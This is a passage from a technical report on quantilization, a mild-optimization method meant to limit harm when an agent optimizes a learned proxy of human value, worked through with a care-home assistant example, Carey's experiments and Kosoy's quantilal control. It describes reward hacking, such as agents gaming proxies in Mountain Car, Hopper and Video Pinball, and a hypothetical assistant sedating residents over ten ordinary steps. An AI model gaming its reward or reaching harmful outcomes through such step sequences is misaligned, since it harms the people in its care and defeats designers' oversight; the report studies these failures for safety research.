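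For the care home, suppose the designers check 1,000 randomly drawn staff plans and find that g agrees with f on all of them. They can then be 95 percent confident that g diverges on fewer than 0.3 percent of staff plans. If f and g both range from −100 to 100, no error exceeds 200 points, so k is at most 0.003 × 200 = 0.6. The stopping rule then gives q = 15 percent and a guarantee of 81.7 points, well above imitation. To justify q = 2 percent, the designers would need to check nearly 10,000 plans without finding a divergence. A sample that large would probably include the sedation plan, and the designers could then correct g.

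These figures depend heavily on the largest possible error. For example, g overrates the plan that stops the residents' heart medicine by 50,000 points. If errors of that size are possible, the same 1,000 checks show only that k is below 150, and even the imitator's guarantee is negative. The true average error is about 0.07. Bringing the bound below 0.06, the level needed for q = 2 percent, would take around 2.5 million checks with no divergence. Measuring value on a scale from 0 to 1 does not help, because a good week and an average one would then differ by only a tiny fraction of the scale.

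An even harder problem is that the test requires f, and the designers have only people's ratings. g can match the ratings closely even when the ratings are wrong. For example, raters who saw only photographs of the lounge would approve of the sedation plan, and the test would count this as agreement. The average distance between g and f is at most the distance from g to the ratings plus the distance from the ratings to f. A held-back set of ratings measures only the first of these distances, and adding more ratings of the same kind does not reduce the second.

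More careful judges can reduce the gap by reading the medical notes, visiting the residents and waiting to see how the week turned out. Such judgements take a lot of time and effort, which limits the sample, but the designers need them only for plans that people would ordinarily write. Judging those is much easier than judging every plan a powerful search might find. A usable k therefore seems possible where the worst outcome is limited and people can examine the consequences. No such test gives a useful bound for a general concept of human value, where outcomes can be catastrophic and some effects are seen by no rater.

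### If the agent had correct beliefs about its errors

Preparing for the worst f looks too pessimistic if the agent knows something about its own mistakes. An ideally rational agent would assign a probability to every possible f, given all its evidence, including the score g. It could then choose the plan with the highest expected f. It would expect a very high score to be partly due to error and would discount it. On average, its chosen plans would turn out as well as it predicted, and it would not need a quantilizer.

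How much to discount a score depends on how the errors are distributed. If true values and errors follow the same bell curve around zero, the expected f is half the score, so the plan with the highest score is still the best choice. If the size of the error varies a lot from plan to plan, an extremely high score usually comes from a very large error. The expected f of such a plan falls back towards the average, so a plan with a more moderate score is better.

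The weak point is how the agent acquires correct beliefs. In the care home, suppose it thinks g might overrate the sedation plan by 198 points. If it gives this a probability of 1 percent, the plan's expected value is still 96, the highest in the table. At 10 percent, the expected value drops to 78, below the music group. The agent avoids sedation only if the probability is above about 3.5 percent, and it can't learn that probability from its training records because they contain no sedated residents. The best plans under a set of beliefs are often ones with little data, so the choice depends mainly on the agent's initial assumptions.

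An agent that maximizes expected f under imperfect beliefs is still maximizing a proxy. This proxy may be better than g because it accounts for known errors, but a hard search will favor plans where the beliefs are too optimistic. The same problem recurs if the agent also has beliefs about how good those beliefs are. Quantilization requires less knowledge, only a limit on the average error over γ, but it sacrifices some performance. A designer can combine the two by using expected f as the score g, so that the quantilizer only has to guard against the remaining errors.

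### An optimizer with a few bits of choice

Another objection is that a quantilizer is just an ordinary optimizer with a short output. In a fixed list of plans drawn at random from γ, about one plan in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q, so an optimizer can usually find one within the first small multiple of 1/q places. Naming its position takes about log2(1/q) bits, plus a small constant. An optimizer limited to that many bits of output can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer.

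The comparison also works in reverse if γ consists of random strings of instructions. A strategy that takes n bits to write down then makes up roughly 1/2ⁿ of γ. A quantilizer with q slightly below that fraction performs at least as well as the best n-bit strategy. According to this argument, if limiting a superintelligent system's output to n bits is not enough to make it safe, quantilization is not enough either.

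This second half assumes a base distribution of random behaviour. Almost all random motor commands would leave a coffee-making robot twitching on the floor, so a quantilizer would need an extremely small q before it made any coffee. With q that small, optimization mostly determines what the robot does, and the 1/q bound permits an enormous increase in harm. Suppose instead that the base distribution γ comes from people who steer the robot with a joystick and succeed half the time. At q = 25 percent, the quantilizer keeps only successful attempts, provided that g scores them above the failures. It is then equivalent to an imitator of people plus 2 bits of optimization.

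The equivalence measures how much a quantilizer adds to its base distribution, γ. At q = 1 percent, the quantilizer contributes about 6.6 bits of choice, and at q = one in a million, about 20. The rest of the plan comes from γ. If γ is human, these bits select among things people would do, most of which are harmless, whereas the same number of bits applied to a random γ rarely selects anything useful.

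### The cost of finding the top fraction

An agent can carry out the rule by sampling when q is moderate, but at q = one in a million it has to draw and score about a million plans for each one it keeps. A designer would then want a system that searches for good plans directly, but no known method does this efficiently in general while respecting the cap on every plan. Training such a system is also difficult, because the guarantee concerns f, and training normally requires an objective that the designers can measure.

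One possible remedy is to weaken the adversary by guarding only against costs that a second network can find. The designers train this network to find costs that are low on average under γ and high for the agent's plans. They train the agent at the same time to keep its score high despite those costs. In another version, the second network bets on whether a plan came from the agent or from γ. If it can't profit from bets that some plans are more than 1/q times as likely to come from the agent as from γ, it has found no violation of the cap.

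Both methods replace a proof about all possible costs with a test against the costs that a network can learn. Losing the proof is serious when g is itself a learned concept. If the aspects of wellbeing that g omits are hard for a network to represent, a second network of the same kind may omit them too. The betting version is safer in this respect because it compares only the plans' probabilities and does not have to represent what makes a plan harmful. It may still fail to detect a rare plan that the agent chooses much too often, because the network gets few examples of it.

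### Competence and objectives fixed in advance

Taylor uses an adversary to show what could go wrong under a given error limit. Marklund and colleagues consider a highly capable agent that maximizes a proxy reward fixed in advance. They calculate how much a designer would have to convey about human preferences to make unrestricted optimization safe.

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information about the true reward that the proxy must contain. Let v be the lowest value the designer would accept as safe, and u the value the agent reaches by optimizing an arbitrary reward, both between 0 and 1, with negative rewards counted as zero when computing u. Let a be the highest attainability of any outcome, meaning the chance that a capable agent can bring about that exact outcome if it tries. Then

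information in bits ≥ (1/a) · [v · log2(v/u) + (1 − v) · log2((1 − v)/(1 − u))].

The expression in square brackets grows with the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. It is multiplied by 1/a because the agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the designer has to supply roughly 1/a alternatives. With invented values of v = 0.5 and u = one in a million, the bracket comes to about 9 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a 1 in a billion chance, the proxy must contain at least 9 billion bits about what people want.

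The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other, however similar. Human values have far more structure than this. Someone who learns that residents enjoy garden walks on Mondays can infer that they will probably enjoy them on Tuesdays, and a learned value concept relies on such patterns. The amount of information really needed could therefore be much smaller than the formula suggests. The theorem is better evidence that the danger can grow with competence than it is for how many bits a real designer would need.

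Their second theorem concerns an agent with limited optimization. It begins with P₀, a uniform distribution over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing specific about the environment or the true reward. The agent then chooses the distribution P that maximizes

λ · (expected proxy reward under P) − KL(P‖P₀).

The KL term measures the average log probability ratio between P and P₀, so a small λ keeps the agent close to P₀. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the limit on the information in the proxy, some proxy within that limit and some positive λ do better on average than the best uninformed policy. This holds whenever there are finitely many policies and outcomes and the policies in P₀ sometimes differ in true value.

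The proof uses a proxy that is a scaled-down copy of the true reward with random noise added. At λ = 0, the agent draws from P₀. As λ increases from 0, the average true reward initially rises at a rate proportional to how much the policies in P₀ differ in true value. The first small step away from the base distribution is therefore an improvement, even with a very poor proxy. The theorem does not establish how far the agent can go before further optimization does harm. It also assumes that the proxy's noise is independent of the true reward, which is a more favorable assumption than Taylor's assumption of an adversary.

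Quantilization caps each plan's probability ratio, while this agent's rule penalizes the average log ratio. Its base distribution can also be much better than P₀, since it can come from competent people. Marklund and colleagues mention two limits already in use: keeping a trained policy close to its starting model and stopping training early. They add that any such limit also reduces the value a system can produce.

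They suggest reducing this sacrifice by letting the proxy keep changing after deployment. The designer could comment on what the agent does, or the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of. A quantilizer could use this feedback to improve g, but a smaller q would be justified only after new checks on plans from γ showed that the average error had fallen.

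## What the proof assumes about the errors of a learned concept

The cost bound assumes that the learned concept g may overrate plans but never underrates them. In the care home, g can leave out a harm, such as a sedative's effect on people, but not a benefit. A concept learned from ratings could easily leave out both. Carey analyzed the guarantee when g can err in either direction and found that quantilization is the best policy in only one of three cases.

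### The robust reward problem

Carey divides the value of a plan into an explicit reward, which is the score the agent receives, and an implicit reward, which is everything else the designer cares about. With g as the explicit reward and I as the implicit one,

f(x) = g(x) + I(x).

The implicit reward is the cost with its sign reversed, I = −c. It is negative for the sedation plan, because g misses a harm, and positive for any plan with a benefit that g misses.

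The agent knows g but not I. It also has demonstrations, examples of people doing the task, which play the part of γ. Carey calls the demonstrations k-adequate if they lose at most k points of implicit reward on average:

E_γ[I] ≥ −k.

This condition rests on the idea that a good teacher must demonstrate anything the instructions leave out. Staff who never mention sedatives when they rate a week still convey their view of sedatives by almost never using them. A solution to the robust reward problem is the policy with the highest guaranteed average f across all the implicit rewards that meet this condition and stay within any limits the designers know.

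Taylor's 2016 game has nearly the same form, but it limits the average size of the error, so missed benefits and missed harms both count toward the limit k. Under Carey's condition they cancel out, so the condition can hold even if some plans have enormous hidden harms, as long as others have equally large hidden benefits.

### Three limits on what g can miss

Suppose first that g can underrate a plan by at most b points but can overrate it by any amount. Taylor's original premise is the special case b = 0. Since c + b is never negative, the cost bound applies to it, and E_Q[c + b] ≤ (k + b)/q. Subtracting b from both sides gives

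E_Q[c] ≤ k/q + b · (1 − q)/q.

With a suitable q, a quantilizer still has the best guarantee of any policy. But at q = 10 percent, each point of b, the possible underrating, lowers the guarantee by 9 points. If b is 5, the guarantee in the care home falls from 86.4 to 41.4, well below the 66.5 of plain imitation. The adversary can hide a harm of 162 points in the school visits and keep the net average within the limit by making every other plan 5 points better than it looks. The designers can increase the guarantee to about 72 by raising q to 50 percent.

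If the limits are reversed, so that g can overrate a plan by at most d points but underrate it by any amount, a maximizer guarantees the highest g minus d, and an imitator guarantees the average g of γ minus k. Carey's proof shows that every other policy guarantees at most a weighted average of these two figures, so no policy can guarantee more than the higher one. A quantilizer does badly because it drops some plans. The adversary can give a dropped plan a huge hidden benefit that offsets a loss of d points on every plan the quantilizer keeps. The quantilizer therefore suffers the same loss as the maximizer but starts from a lower g.

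The third case has no limit in either direction, and only an exact imitator has any guarantee. The table gives the guaranteed average f for the ten care home plans if the net average cost under γ is at most 0.0198 points.

| What the designers know about g | Imitator | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never underrates a plan | 66.5 | 86.4 | −100 |
| It underrates no plan by more than 5 points | 66.5 | 41.4 | about −50,000 |
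| It overrates no plan by more than 10 points | 66.5 | 76.6 | 88 |
| Nothing | 66.5 | none | none |

### A hidden benefit that offsets a hidden harm

An example with two plans shows why the third case is so severe. Suppose the staff write only garden walks and film afternoons, each half the time, and g gives them 77 and 66 points. Nobody knows that the walks do a million points of harm and the films a million points of good. The average implicit reward of a staff plan is zero, so the demonstrations are adequate even for k = 0.

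An imitator chooses each plan half the time, so the harm and the benefit cancel and its average f is 71.5, the same as its average g. A quantilizer at q = 50 percent always chooses the walks and loses a million points. Even an agent that chooses the walks 50.1 percent of the time loses 2,000 points on average. The adversary could have picked a billion, so the loss has no limit. Choosing the films more often doesn't help, because the adversary can swap the harm and the benefit.

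The same argument applies to a network that imitates people slightly inaccurately. The network also chooses some plans more often than people do, so even this kind of imitation has a guarantee only in theory.

The example depends on the designers knowing only the net average. If they know that the average size of the error is at most k, as in Taylor's game, the cost bound needs no premise about sign:

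E_Q[c] ≤ E_Q[|c|] ≤ E_γ[|c|]/q ≤ k/q.

Small errors in both directions then do little damage. Suppose g underrates a tenth of staff plans by 5 points and its other errors average 0.0198 points. The average size of the error is about 0.52 points, so a quantilizer at q = 10 percent loses at most 5.2 points and guarantees about 81. If the designers knew only the net average and the 5-point limit, they could guarantee just 41.4. But in the example with the walks and the films, k would be a million, and the guarantee would be useless. The premise that cost is never negative therefore matters most when g misses very large effects that cancel under γ.

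### What a learned concept can miss

Some missed benefits don't undermine the argument. When a resident dies, the staff might hold a memorial afternoon. People cry, so a concept that relies on contented faces gives the plan a low score, although the residents value it highly. A quantilizer will drop the plan, and the home loses something good that its staff would have provided, but the loss is limited.

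Missing the value of precautions is more dangerous. Suppose most staff plans include night checks on residents who might fall. The checks don't change anyone's face the next day, and they use up hours that could go to music and outings, so plans without them will tend to rank higher under g. Suppose also that omitting the checks loses 500 points on average, because now and then someone lies injured until morning. If 1 staff plan in 100 omits them, the average loss across all plans is 5 points, and at q = 10 percent it could rise to 50. The ranking is the same whether we call the checks a hidden benefit or their absence a hidden harm, so what matters is how rarely people omit them.

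Distant effects are harder still. In 2015 Taylor suggested that most ordinary actions may be either very good or very bad in the long run, because small changes can grow into large ones. For example, moving a school visit from Monday to Tuesday changes which people meet, which affects other things for decades. The harms and benefits could be huge but still cancel out on average across the actions people usually take. Taylor worried that a quantilizer might keep most of the expected harm but lose the benefit that balanced it.

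How far the effects of small acts spread is an open question. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, investigated whether human behaviour is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow until it can't be predicted. It found that chaos is at least possible on all or almost all of the relevant scales, from brains to societies, but said the answer was less clear than it had hoped.

Large distant effects that are unrelated to how g ranks plans cancel within the top slice much as they do in γ, so they don't make a quantilizer worse than people. The two-plan example is disastrous because the adversary attaches the harm to the higher-scoring plan. A very capable agent might create the same link without an adversary. Suppose it foresees that one timetable will lead to a newspaper story that brings the home donations and forces a neighbouring home to close. If g counts the donations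 but not the closure, the distant harm comes with a high score. A less capable agent would have foreseen neither effect, so neither would have affected its ranking.

The limit on exit probability, ε/q, does not depend on the sign of the errors, so it holds in all three cases. But if most ordinary plans have large effects that g leaves out, most of γ lies outside the region of agreement. ε is then close to 1, and the limit gives no useful guarantee.

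### When the first case is reasonable

In *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post on the same results, Carey asks which case fits reality. He rejects the second because an AI system's actions could do astronomical harm. He thinks the third best fits a fully general, autonomous task, since the demonstrated actions may have complicated effects on everything later. Imitation is at least safe in theory in that case, and he suggests working on systems that imitate human reasoning, for example by emulating brains or by splitting problems into pieces that people could solve. The drawback is that these systems would mainly think faster than people rather than better.

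For limited tasks Carey considers the first case possible, if four conditions hold:

1. A moderate improvement on the human demonstrator is enough.
2. Everything important is either in the explicit reward or in the demonstrations.
3. The system does not reduce how often people's actions have enormous unseen benefits.
4. The explicit reward rises steeply enough among the better plans to make a departure from imitation worthwhile.

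The care home easily meets the first and fourth assumptions, since a good week is all anyone wants and the best tenth of plans scores about 20 points above the average. The second depends partly on habit. It holds for night checks if the staff nearly always include them, but not if half the staff forget. The third is the hardest to verify, because it concerns benefits that nobody sees. It is more plausible for a weekly timetable than for a research programme or a government budget, where a rare great success may account for much of the value and look unpromising beforehand.

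A comment on *Explained simply: quantilizers* similarly argues that the method suits a designer who can easily specify a policy known to be safe but can say almost nothing about the cost except that it is never negative. Many designers of learned concepts fit this description quite well, except that they can't say the cost is never negative.

Readers of Carey's post raised another difficulty with k, using the example of a school that pays teachers according to their pupils' test scores. A school that hires at random from the high-scoring teachers does well if the amount of false performance among them is fixed and limited. But teachers who know about the rule can teach to the test, and nobody in the discussion had an argument that the false performance would then stay limited. Similarly, if the care home's staff learn which plans the assistant tends to pick and want their own plans chosen,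 they may start writing for g, and a value of k measured the year before would no longer hold.

### Where the costs lie in the ranking

Whether a quantilizer will do well depends on where the high-cost plans are in the ranking, as well as on the premise about sign. In a plot of plans with g on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical axis, the favourable shape has three parts. Most plans have a mediocre g and a low cost, a smaller group has a higher g and still a low cost, and a very thin tail has the highest g and a high cost. A well-chosen slice of γ then consists mostly of the middle group.

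Quantilization can fail in three ways. In the first, all the plans with a high g are harmful, so no small q helps and the fault is in g. The other two failures can occur even when the shape is favourable. If q is too large (50 percent in the care home), the slice fills with mediocre plans and the average f is mediocre. If q is too small (0.01 percent), the slice contains only the harmful tail.

*AISC team report* (2023), from an AI safety research programme, describes a simulation with a similar pattern. The simulation includes safe actions, whose true values vary little, and unsafe actions, whose true values vary a lot and have almost no connection with the score. Among the safe actions, those with higher scores are better. Unsafe actions outnumber safe ones at the extreme scores, so the average true value falls there.

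The effect of optimizing a learned concept depends on how common very large errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that optimizing a measure can damage the goal if the gap between them has a long tail, meaning that huge gaps are rare but not extremely rare. A designer who has seen only ordinary plans has few observations of the tail of the distribution of errors across plans.

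The boundary between harmless and harmful plans need not be a single point either. The *AISC team report* includes an example, which the team calls a rollercoaster, where errors cluster around several values. Suppose true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and g is usually either right or wrong by a whole point. A plan that scores 0.4 is then probably a good one that g rates correctly, but a plan that scores 0.6 is probably a bad one that g overrates by a point. As the score rises further towards 1.5, the expected true value climbs again. If a designer could observe f while changing q in small steps, they could see results get worse, then better, then worse.

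### Sampling near the maximum

In a variant of the rule, the agent samples from all plans whose g is within some percentage of the highest g, whatever their share of γ. This variant is less likely to include mediocre plans but more likely to leave only harmful ones. In the care home example, the highest g is 98. With a margin of 10 percent, only sedation and the chosen activities qualify. If the agent samples them in proportion to γ, it picks sedation 1 time in 200, and its average f is about 90. With a margin of 5 percent, only sedation qualifies.

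The variant is also sensitive to the size of a single error. If g gave sedation 150 points instead of 98, the cut-off at a 10 percent margin would rise to 135 and exclude every other plan. An ordinary quantilizer would behave as before, because sedation would still rank first and make up 0.01 percent of γ. The cap of 1/q does not hold for the variant in general, because the plans near the maximum can have an arbitrarily small total probability under γ.

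Capping the score fixes much of this. A designer who needs one paperclip can give the agent full marks for making one and no extra marks for making more, and can leave out simple tools so that there is clearly a harmless way to make it. If one safe plan gets full marks, many similar ones probably do too. In the care home, capping the score at 85 points gives sedation, the chosen activities and the school visits the same top score. Together they make up 5 percent of γ, so sampling among them in proportion to γ is the same as quantilizing at q = 5 percent. The agent picks sedation 1 time in 500, and its average f is about 89.

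This relies on people judging correctly that enough safe plans reach the cap. They can do so for goals like making a paperclip or having a pleasant week. A designer can also use a tightly restricted AI system to explore how many plans reach each level of g, but this search can't reveal the cost, which depends on f.

### Carey's experiments

Carey tested the method on three altered versions of standard control tasks and games. In each, the agent learned from a proxy reward while Carey measured a different true reward.

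| Task | Proxy reward (g) | True reward (f) | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, a car in a valley between two hills | How far right the car is at each step | Reaching the finish in few steps | 901 |
| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | Average forward lean at the ankle | Staying up and moving forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball, an Atari game | Score in the game | Score minus a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers | 380 |

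Carey played Mountain Car himself. He and a student volunteer produced the Hopper runs in about four hours, and the paper's separate counts for each of them add up to 3,735 runs. The pinball runs came from a public dataset. For each quantilizer, he ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a network to copy those in the top fraction. He compared the results with a network that copied all the demonstrations and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy.

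The maximizers all gamed their proxies. The car stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player trapped the ball where it could bounce indefinitely. For Mountain Car, Carey chose a learning algorithm that performs well when it receives the true reward, so the proxy, not the algorithm, probably caused the failure. The quantilizers earned more true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks.

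The quantilizers did less well against the imitator. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, but those with a larger q did not improve on it by much. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. The abstract's statement that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad. The paper also reports the range of q inconsistently. The text gives 0.125 to 0.5, but the results figure shows values from 0.01 to 0.5, and the only clear improvement over imitation was at q = 0.01, outside the range in the text.

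In theory, the method should work best in Video Pinball, where the penalty can only lower the true reward. The proxy therefore never underrates a policy, and the first case applies. In the other two tasks, the implicit reward isn't limited in this way, and the quantilizers had no guarantee. Yet the method did best in Hopper. One reason may be that human runs that leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the top-ranked runs were better to copy.

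The Video Pinball result is weak evidence against the theorem. The quantilizers' proxy reward showed no clear trend as q fell, so the networks apparently failed to reproduce the higher scores of the runs they copied. A shortage of data may have contributed, since the top 1 percent of the demonstrations amounts to about 38 runs in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. The Mountain Car result is more worrying, because the proxy reward did rise as q fell, while the true reward stayed below the imitator's. This would be expected if the proxy was selecting worse runs, though Carey ran each quantilizer with only five random seeds and the differences were modest.

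The comparison with the maximizers is also a fairly easy test, because Carey chose proxies that were open to gaming. The experiments show that copying human behaviour that scores well can avoid gross failures of a known kind. But none of the three proxies was a learned score, so the experiments do not measure how the errors of a learned value concept are distributed.

### Later tests

There appears to be no published replication of the three tasks. Everitt and colleagues tested a quantilizing agent in a small gridworld two years before Carey. They stressed that the strength of their guarantees depends heavily on their assumptions. In 2023, the *AISC team report* still listed empirical tests of milder forms of optimization as work in progress.

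Later work on reward hacking has mostly tried other remedies. *MONA* (2025), a paper on agents that game their rewards over several steps, mentions quantile-based limits only as an alternative, and objects that it is hard to tune the allowable quantile and choose the right distribution. Carey's results support the objection about tuning, since the best q differed between tasks and could be found only by using the true reward. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) resembles Carey's study in design. It builds a known gap between proxy and true reward into the environment, so that a remedy's effect on the gap can be measured exactly. It tests constrained reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximizes its reward subject to limits on a separate cost. A designer has to specify that cost beforehand, but the costs missing from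 a learned value concept are ones that nobody has specified.

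## Repeated decisions, long plans and successor agents

The ε/q bound applies to a single draw from γ. An assistant that runs a care home makes a new choice every week, and some of its plans take many choices to carry out. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. How poorly they behave depends on whether individually harmless steps can combine into something harmful.

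### Ten ordinary steps

Suppose sedating the residents takes ten steps on ten successive days. The assistant asks a doctor to review sleeping problems, requests a sedative for occasional use, orders a larger stock, moves the medicine round to the evening, and so on until the drug is in everyone's drinks. Staff take each step 10 percent of the time, for their own reasons. If their choices on different days are independent, the probability that they complete the sequence is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion.

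Now suppose the assistant quantilizes each day's step separately at q = 10 percent. It scores each step by where that step is likely to lead, and the sedated home has the highest g, so the step towards sedation ranks first on day one. That step has a probability of 10 percent under γ, so it fills the whole top 10 percent and the assistant takes it with certainty. The same happens on the other nine days. The assistant therefore completes the sequence every time, although each step became only ten times as likely as under γ.

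The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Quantilizing can multiply every factor by up to 1/q, so for a sequence of T steps the cap becomes

Q(x₁, …, x_T) ≤ γ(x₁, …, x_T)/q^T.

A designer can lower this cap by keeping more of γ at each step. For no sequence to be more than ten times as likely as it is under γ, the agent must keep 79 percent of γ at each of 10 steps, 96 percent at each of 52 weekly steps, or 99.4 percent at each of 365 daily steps. An agent that keeps 99.4 percent mostly imitates γ and leaves out only the worst 0.6 percent.

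The example is pessimistic in one respect: it assumes that staff choose each step without regard to the earlier ones. Real staff who found nine of the ten steps completed would probably foresee the outcome. If only 1 in 10,000 of them would then put the drug in the drinks, the assistant takes the last step at most 1 time in 1,000. γ gives this protection only if it describes what people do after seeing everything that has happened so far, rather than how often staff order medicine in general.

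### When the risk only adds up

Repetition is much less dangerous under two conditions. The costs of the separate decisions must add up, with no extra harm from their combination. γ must also be safe in every situation the agent reaches, so that whatever the agent has done so far, a plan drawn from γ has at most a probability ε of leaving the region of agreement. Each decision then has an exit probability of at most ε/q, and the chance of at least one exit in T decisions is at most the sum:

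exit probability over T decisions ≤ T · ε/q.

In the care home, with ε at 1 in 10,000 and q at 10 percent, the limit for a year of weekly plans is 5.2 percent for the assistant and 0.52 percent for the staff. The assistant's expected cost for the year is about 10.3 points, compared with 1.03 for the staff. Both of the assistant's figures stay at ten times the staff's, however long it works. Taylor analysed a similar case, a series of independent games in which scores and costs both add up.

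The ten-step plan breaks the second condition. After nine steps, the tenth, an ordinary action, puts a sedative in the drinks. Staff who choose without regard to earlier steps take that action 10 percent of the time, so ε in that situation is 10 percent, a thousand times its value in a normal week. The limit of ε/q rises to 100 percent.

Failure can also build up gradually, without a hidden plan. Suppose that each week the home can replace one human contact with an artificial companion, reverse an earlier replacement, or change nothing. Staff make a replacement in 10 percent of weeks and reverse one in another 10 percent. These changes mostly cancel, so after 150 weeks the home is typically within about five or six replacements of where it began. If replacements score slightly higher on g than the other options, an assistant that quantilizes each week at q = 10 percent makes one every week.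 After 150 weeks the residents might spend their days with simulations of dead spouses and absent children.

Nobody has run such a home, so γ has no record of what competent people do there. A model trained on staff behaviour can still produce plans for it, but only by extrapolating from very different homes. The human value concept may be unsettled too, since people disagree about whether a resident who is happy with a simulated husband is well off, and many have never thought about it. Each weekly change was ordinary, but together they led to a situation in which nobody has tested whether g and f agree. The assumption that γ is safe everywhere is more plausible for tasks that start afresh each time, such as writing a menu, than for tasks in which the agent gradually reshapes its own surroundings.

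### One draw for the whole year

The agent can avoid compounding by quantilizing once over complete policies, which are rules that fix what to do in every situation that might arise during the year. The agent draws many policies from γ, scores each by its predicted results for the whole year, picks one at random from the top fraction and follows it to the end. This is a single decision, so the original bound applies. At q = 10 percent, the ten-step sedation plan has a probability of at most one in a billion.

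The price is a large loss of performance. The table uses the ten care home plans and treats γ as 52 independent weekly draws.

| Rule | Largest increase in the probability of any year-long sequence | Average weekly g |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the staff | none | 66.5 |
| Quantilize each week at q = 95.7% | 10 times | 68.2 |
| Quantilize the whole year at q = 10% | 10 times | about 70 |
| Quantilize each week at q = 10% | 10⁵² times | 86.6 |

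Good and bad weeks largely cancel within a year, so even the best tenth of years is only slightly better than average. Reducing q to one in a million raises the average to only about 75. The gain would be larger if some staff consistently wrote better plans than others, because whole years would then differ more.

This remedy also requires γ's policies to be safe over the whole year. Even if each action in a policy is likely on its own, the combination may be one that no person would follow. Drawing each action from a model of staff behaviour gives realistic years only if the model captures how people respond to the results of their earlier choices. Ideally, designers would record people doing the entire job, but there are far fewer records of complete years than of single weeks.

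Everitt and colleagues describe another way in which sampling whole policies can fail. If a single state has a falsely high reward and many routes lead into and out of it, many different policies earn high scores by passing through it, while policies that earn their reward elsewhere score less. Sampling among the best policies then mostly selects ones that pass through that state. Whether this happens depends on the base distribution γ, since a human base distribution might contain few of those routes.

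### Quantilal control

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed in 2018 a version of the rule that limits where an agent spends its time. It applies to a finite Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice with finitely many states and actions. At each step the agent sees the current state and chooses an action, and the probabilities of the next state depend only on that state and action. In this report's notation, g(s) is the reward the agent sees in state s.

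A reference policy σ, such as the behaviour of the care home's staff, replaces γ. The true value of a state s is g(s) minus an unknown, non-negative penalty c(s). The designers know only that the average penalty under σ is at most k. As in Taylor's game, the agent looks for the policy with the best worst-case result against an adversary, who here chooses the penalties. Kosoy calls such a policy quantilal.

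Kosoy's key assumption is that a penalty depends only on the state, whatever path led there, and that penalties add up over time. Let Z_π(s) be the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less if the agent discounts the future. The guarantee then has the same form as Taylor's, with shares of time in place of the probabilities of plans:

average of g under Z_π − k · (largest value of Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s)).

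If residents under the staff's care are sedated 0.01 percent of the time and k is 0.0198, a policy that keeps them sedated half the time has a ratio of 5,000 and could lose 99 points, more than the highest g in the table. The rule also penalizes the gradual move to artificial companions, because a home run by the staff would almost never reach 150 replacements.

The rule is less restrictive where the weeks are independent. An assistant that can switch freely between the ten plans may spend ten times as much of the year on the school visits as the staff would. Its average g can then reach 86.6 with a ratio of only 10, because an unusual sequence of ordinary weeks incurs no extra penalty. But the description of a state has to include everything that matters about the past. If it records today's medicine order but omits last week's, the final step towards sedation looks ordinary.

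Kosoy proves that there is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the current state and the number of steps taken so far. If the agent discounts the future geometrically, so that each step counts for a fixed fraction of the one before, there is also a stationary quantilal policy, which depends only on the current state. The proof replaces a policy that depends on history with one that takes each action as often, on average, as the original did in the same state. Both policies spend the same share of time in each state, so they have the same guarantee.

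Quantilal policies may have to choose actions at random, whereas ordinary problems always have an optimal policy that does not. Unlike ordinary optimal policies, they also depend on where the process starts, because the starting point affects which states σ visits and therefore where the adversary can place penalties. If σ is stationary, the best guarantee converges as the agent gives more weight to the distant future, so long horizons do not make it arbitrarily bad.

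Computing a quantilal policy is not fundamentally harder than ordinary planning. The unknowns are the share of time spent in each combination of state and action, plus the largest ratio. Time flowing into a state must equal time flowing out, which is a linear equation. The cap on each ratio is a linear inequality, and the guarantee is also linear. A standard linear programming method can therefore solve the problem in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem's description. Kosoy first gave an algorithm for an approximately quantilal policy and later added that an exact one can also be computed in polynomial time.

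The method is difficult to apply in practice because it requires a list of every state, and a realistic description of a care home has far too many. The method also assumes that the agent knows how actions change the world and how often people visit each state. Kosoy left unknown environments, hidden states and continuous state spaces for later work.

### Choosing a state and staying there

Everitt and colleagues avoided compounding in a simpler way. Their agent, which an earlier section introduced, makes one random choice among well-rewarded states and stays in the chosen one. Its guarantee takes a few lines to derive. Suppose n of N states are corrupt, and the agent keeps the states with an observed reward of at least δ, on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that at least (1 − δ)N states clear the threshold. The chance of choosing a corrupt one is then at most n/((1 − δ)N), and every other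 choice is worth at least δ. The average true reward is therefore at least

δ · (1 − n/((1 − δ)N)).

This is highest at δ = 1 − √(n/N), where it equals (1 − √(n/N))². Regret is how much less an agent earns than one that knows the true rewards. The agent that knows the true rewards earns at most 1 per step, so the long-run regret per step is at most 1 − (1 − √(n/N))².

In most real tasks, an agent cannot earn its reward by staying in one state, so Everitt and colleagues define a second agent, which samples among policies that earn their rewards in different states. It assigns each candidate policy a non-overlapping set of states, each of which must contribute enough of that policy's reward. It then draws one of these states at random and follows that state's policy. The agent favours policies that spread their reward over many states, since a few corrupt states do them less harm. But an agent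 that spends 90 percent of its time travelling between rewarding states can have a threshold of at most 0.1, which makes the guarantee very weak. Everitt and colleagues present this agent for theoretical purposes only, because it would have to estimate the value of every stationary policy.

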